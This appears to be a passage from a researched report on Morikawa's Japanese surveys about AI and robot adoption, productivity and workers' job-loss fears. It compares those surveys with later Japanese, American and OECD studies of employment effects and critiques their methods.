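Morikawa connects these answers to the confidence of workers in health care and education, who may have understood that customers want human contact. This is plausible for doctors and teachers, but less so for people who care for the elderly. They belong to the same "health care and welfare" group, yet far fewer respondents insisted on a human for their work. Respondents also weren't given prices or quality to compare, so someone who wanted a human teacher might still choose a much cheaper machine.

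People aged 60 or over were generally more likely than those in their forties to want humans to provide services, but they were also more willing to have machines care for the elderly and sick at home. In the Japanese version, Morikawa suggests that they might prefer a machine because they wouldn't worry about burdening it. People who lived with a family member in need of care were less keen on machines providing such care.

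The tables for these questions label their figures as marginal effects, meaning changes in probability, but the figures appear to be ordinary probit coefficients. For child rearing, the figure is 0.3732 for people in their twenties and 0.2381 for people in their thirties. If those were changes in probability, these two age groups alone would push the overall share above the 8.5% who chose this answer.

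The Japanese version also reports answers to a broader question about how AI and robots would affect people's daily lives. Half of the respondents (50.1%) expected a positive effect, 7.8% expected a negative one, and 42.1% could not say either way. The age table for this question has its headings in reverse order, so half of the respondents appear to have expected harm.

Workers with more education were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on their lives. The share was 43.3% among high-school graduates, 57.0% among university graduates and 61.2% among postgraduates. Science graduates were also more positive than other graduates, by about the same margin as university graduates over high-school graduates. Education was much less consistently related to fears about jobs, and university graduates were no less likely to think that AI might take theirs.

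## What have later surveys confirmed or changed?

Morikawa surveyed firms again in January and February 2019, this time asking separately whether they used AI, big data and robots. Of the 15,000 firms that received the questionnaire, 2,535 replied.

### AI and industrial robots go with different workforces

Only 3.1% of firms used AI and 3.3% used big data, but 16.3% used robots, and among manufacturers the share was 26.2%. Firms with a larger share of graduates, and especially of postgraduates, were more likely to use or intend to use AI and big data. Among manufacturers, the share of postgraduates had no significant relationship with using or intending to use robots, while a larger share of other graduates was associated with a lower likelihood, significant at the 1% level. Outside manufacturing, where firms are more likely to want service robots, firms with more postgraduates were again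 more interested. Morikawa's explanation is that firms use AI and data analysis for prediction and office tasks, but industrial robots for production.

The 2015 questions grouped AI and robots together, although the two technologies are associated with different workforces. The 2019 survey only partly corrected this, because its questions about effects on business and jobs still combined them.

The 2019 result for AI also rested mostly on plans, since about 14 firms intended to use AI for every one that already did. Two further surveys, in late 2021 and the winter of 2023–24, included more actual users. Morikawa (2024) pooled all three surveys in *日本企業・労働者のAI利用と生産性* ("AI Use and Productivity among Japanese Firms and Workers") and estimated that firms with a postgraduate share ten percentage points higher were 1.9 percentage points more likely to use AI. That difference is sizeable, given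 that between 3% and 10% of firms used AI. The same firms were 1.6 points less likely to use robots, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

### What firms expected after 2015

*Use of AI and Its Impact on Business* (Morikawa, 2019) reports that by early 2019 a majority of firms expected AI and robots to affect their business positively, up from 27.5% in 2015. A relatively large number still expected to employ fewer people.

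The 2024 paper reports expectations only for firms that already used AI, based on about 450 answers across the three surveys. More of these firms expected job losses than job gains, and many expected wages to rise. Almost none expected harm to their business or productivity. In 2015, too, firms that were hopeful about their business were more likely than others to expect fewer jobs.

Changes in wording make it impossible to say whether AI users grew more or less pessimistic about jobs. Morikawa asked about the spread of "AI and robots" in 2019 and 2021 but only about AI in the last survey, which also asked about productivity instead of business. More firms answered "don't know" on jobs in the last survey, perhaps because of the new wording, a real increase in uncertainty after generative AI arrived, or both.

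The same firms forecast their total sales and workforce five years ahead. After adjustment for industry, size and year, AI users expected their workforce to grow by 4.5% more than non-users did, and their sales by 9.4% more. This is consistent with their answers about AI, since a firm that expects to need fewer people for a given amount of work can still hire as it grows. Whether a firm says AI will reduce its jobs is therefore a poor predictor of its headcount.

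Morikawa found that AI users were 8.8% more productive than similar non-users, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for each firm's permanent characteristics. Comparisons between firms can therefore be misleading, since the firms that adopted AI may already have been more productive.

### How many workers use AI?

Morikawa's surveys of workers produced two separate series, one for all industries and one for the machinery industry, which includes electronics and vehicles.

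| Date | Workers covered | Use AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | All industries | 5.8% |
| October 2024 | All industries | 8.3% |
| November 2024 | Machinery industry | 14.4% |
| November 2025 | Machinery industry | 34.2% |

Treating the last column as a single trend would greatly exaggerate the growth in AI use, because machinery workers already used AI more than other workers in 2024. The answer options in the all-industry surveys also changed. In 2023, people could answer that they used AI but not at work, and in 2024, Morikawa (2024), in *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity*, replaced this with options about future use. The data still suggest a real increase, since the share using AI rose from 5.3% to 8.3% among people who answered both times.

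A much larger survey supports the 2024 figure. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), a public body under the labour ministry, surveyed 22,000 workers in May and June 2024 and found that 8.4% of employees used AI at work, according to the OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace*. Morikawa's April 2026 newspaper column, *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, put the share of workers using AI at over 20%, more than double the share a year earlier. A Reuters survey in August 2026 found that just 16% of Japanese companies had deployed AI across their operations, while about 60% used it only in some parts, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan’s AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026).

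The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Morikawa (2026), in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asked machinery workers what percentage of their tasks they did with AI and how much more efficient it made them. In 2025, users did an average of 11.5% of their tasks with AI, and the median was only 5%. Multiplying the two answers gives the effect on a worker's overall productivity, so someone who uses AI for 10% of tasks and does those 30% more efficiently is 3% more productive. The average gain among AI users was 3.4%, which raised productivity across the industry by an estimated 1.1%. For the whole economy, Morikawa's estimates rose from 0.5–0.6% in 2024 to over 1% in the 2026 column. All these productivity estimates depend on workers' own judgement of how much AI helps them.

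### Most machinery workers wanted more AI and robots

In the November 2025 survey, Morikawa also asked machinery workers whether their workplace should increase its use of AI and robots. A significant increase was the choice of 12.8%, while 68.7% wanted an increase and 18.5% wanted no increase. Support was about 90% among those who already used AI. It was also stronger among workers who reported labour shortages, even after he adjusted for personal characteristics. Most workers reported a shortage, which 11.8% described as severe and 61.1% as slight.

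Morikawa infers that few machinery workers worry about losing their jobs to AI. The survey question is weak evidence for this because it was about what the workplace should do, and a worker who wants help with too much work can still fear losing the job later. The question also had two favourable answers, one unfavourable answer and no "don't know" option. In the 2016 survey, nearly a third of workers chose "don't know" when asked about losing their jobs. The question also combined AI with robots again, although Morikawa had shown in 2019 how much they differ.

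The sample would have missed the people with the most reason to object. Morikawa invited 2,312 machinery workers from the 2024 survey to take part again and analysed the 1,609 who replied and still worked in the industry. This excluded anyone who had moved to another industry and, as Morikawa acknowledges, anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

### Why surveys of job fears give such different figures

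Surveys in Japan and other countries have measured fear of automation directly, but they measure different things. Inoue (2023) used a survey by the Japanese think tank NIRA in *技術革新と政策需要との関連性* ("The Relationship between Technological Innovation and Policy Demand"). Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 people in the US labour force for *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. The OECD surveyed finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries in 2022, and The Next Web reported the results in *OECD* (2023). More recent American figures come from *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), and from *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* by the polling firm Verasight.

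| Survey | Respondents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morikawa's 2016 survey | Japanese workers | Share who might lose their own job to AI and robots, with no time limit | 29.9% |
| Inoue | Japanese adults | Share who think digitalisation and innovation are likely to end their own or a family member's job | 46% |
| Golin and Rauh | US labour force | Average perceived probability of losing a job, or not finding one, because of automation within ten years | 35% |
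| The Next Web | Finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries | Share worried about losing their job to AI within ten years | About 60% |
| Hartley and colleagues | US workers | Average perceived probability of losing their job to generative AI within two years | 20% |
| Verasight | US adults | Share very or somewhat concerned about AI taking their job in 2026 | 23% |

The NIRA figure of 46% doesn't show that fear in Japan rose by half after 2016. Respondents could say yes because of a spouse's or child's job, and digitalisation covers much more than AI. About 45% of respondents did not work. Also, 13% expected both a job loss in the family and new work they would like to try.

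Golin and Rauh's 35% is the average probability respondents gave of losing their job, not the share who expected to lose it. Almost 40% of respondents put their risk above 50%. Someone who put it at 20% could still have chosen "I might lose my job" in Morikawa's survey.

In the OECD survey, three in five workers had some worry, but only about 20% were very or extremely worried, according to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023). In Verasight's survey, 23% of all respondents were concerned, or about 32% after excluding the 28% who did not work.

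Patterns within a survey are easier to compare than overall levels. Golin and Rauh found more fear among younger workers, as Morikawa had. They asked about a ten-year period, so the young Americans' greater fear can't come simply from thinking about a longer working life. This makes it less likely that the lack of a time period in Morikawa's question explains all of the age difference in Japan, although some older workers will retire before ten years have passed. Golin and Rauh also found more fear among less educated workers, whereas in Japan education had mainly reduced uncertainty.

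To measure a change in fear, surveys need to ask the same question at two dates, as the Pew Research Center has done in the United States about jobs in the country as a whole. Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that the share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that the share rose from 61% to 73% among people aged 18 to 29.

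No later Japanese survey appears to have repeated Morikawa's 2016 question. The closest is the 2024 JILPT survey, which asked workers what they expected over the next ten years. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* reports that many workers, particularly in high-skilled occupations, thought AI was more likely to create jobs than destroy them. Among AI users with low incomes or non-regular jobs, fear of job loss outweighed hope of new jobs. Part-time and agency workers had also felt less secure in 2016, so this difference seems to have lasted, although the two surveys asked different questions.

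### What has happened to employment so far?

Morikawa notes that two studies of Japan, by Dekle (2020) and by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), found that robots increased employment. Inoue explains that robots made industries more productive, so demand for their products grew and the industries needed more workers. According to KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, Adachi and colleagues used the fact that industries rely on different kinds of robots, whose prices fell at different rates. This helps separate cause from effect, because a fall in the price of welding robots, for example, gives some industries a reason to buy them that doesn't depend on their hiring plans.

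These results are evidence against the general assumption that automation reduces employment, but they may not apply to AI, which does different work and is associated with different kinds of employees. The evidence on newer technology is less favourable. In *The Impact of AI and Robots on Employment and Wages*, Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2025) combined a measure of each occupation's automation risk with industry data for 2009 to 2019. They found that investment in information technology had negative effects, which were weaker in industries with less automatable work. Highly educated, younger and male workers were less vulnerable, although young workers had been the most fearful in 2016. However, the data end before generative AI, and information technology includes much besides AI.

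Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, studied AI more directly by tracking firms that applied for AI patents. Total employment at these firms did not fall significantly, and the share of high-skilled workers rose. Patents identify firms that develop AI, not those that only use it, and Inui and colleagues avoid strong causal claims because successful firms may be more likely to develop AI. Across Japan, the OECD found no clear evidence that AI was significantly reducing the number of jobs. It suggests that long-term employment practices and labour shortages may make job losses from AI less common than elsewhere.

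The best recent comparison of firms' expectations with their experience comes from outside Japan. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

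Morikawa's 2015 survey recorded only the direction of the expected change in employment, not its size. In the four-country survey, the expected reduction in jobs was small on average. About two-thirds of that reduction would come from reduced hiring, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This is close to the 2015 Japanese wording, which referred to holding employment down. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

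Reduced hiring hurts people who are looking for work more than those who already have it. Yotzov and colleagues cite an American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and others (2025), which estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. They also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) that found almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024. Morikawa's machinery survey could not detect a loss of entry-level jobs because it left out everyone who entered the workforce between the two rounds.

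### Does AI still favour educated workers?

More educated workers in Japan are still more likely to use AI. In 2023, 5.8% of all workers used it in their jobs. After adjusting for age, occupation, industry and other characteristics, Morikawa found that university graduates were 1.9 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than people with a high school education or less. The difference was 2.9 points for people with a master's degree and 14.2 points for those with a doctorate. Education and income were again associated with greater use in 2024.

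Morikawa takes this as evidence of complementarity, as in the 2015 survey. But educated workers' use of AI doesn't by itself show that it makes them more valuable. If AI lets an analyst write reports twice as fast, the analyst may become more valuable, or the employer may need fewer analysts. A survey would record the same AI use in either case. Morikawa cautioned in 2024 that the pattern held at that time but could change as generative AI spread to more kinds of work.

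Some experiments and workplace studies had already suggested that AI helps less skilled workers most. In the 2024 paper, Morikawa describes a study of Japanese taxi drivers by Kanazawa and others (2022), in which AI that helped drivers find customers raised productivity by about 5% on average, with larger gains for less skilled drivers. A study of an American software company's customer support staff by Brynjolfsson and others (2023) also found the largest gains among the less skilled. Both studies compared people in the same job, so their results are consistent with heavier use of AI in graduate occupations. But they show that the people who use AI most don't necessarily benefit most from it.

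By November 2025, AI was well established in analytical work. Among AI users in the machinery industry, 40.4% used it for research and development, about twice the share for marketing, the next most common use. Morikawa argues that AI mainly complemented these workers, because most used it for only a small part of their work, and that fears of white-collar job losses are premature. But the evidence covers a short period of rapid change. Among workers who used AI in both 2024 and 2025, the share of tasks they did with it rose from 13.3% to 17.6%.

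The 2026 patent study fits the older pattern, since the share of high-skilled workers rose at firms developing AI. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, covered by Konduparty, fits it less well, because worry about job loss was similar across education levels. In that poll, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, so graduates who felt secure in their own jobs could still have answered yes out of concern for a partner or child.
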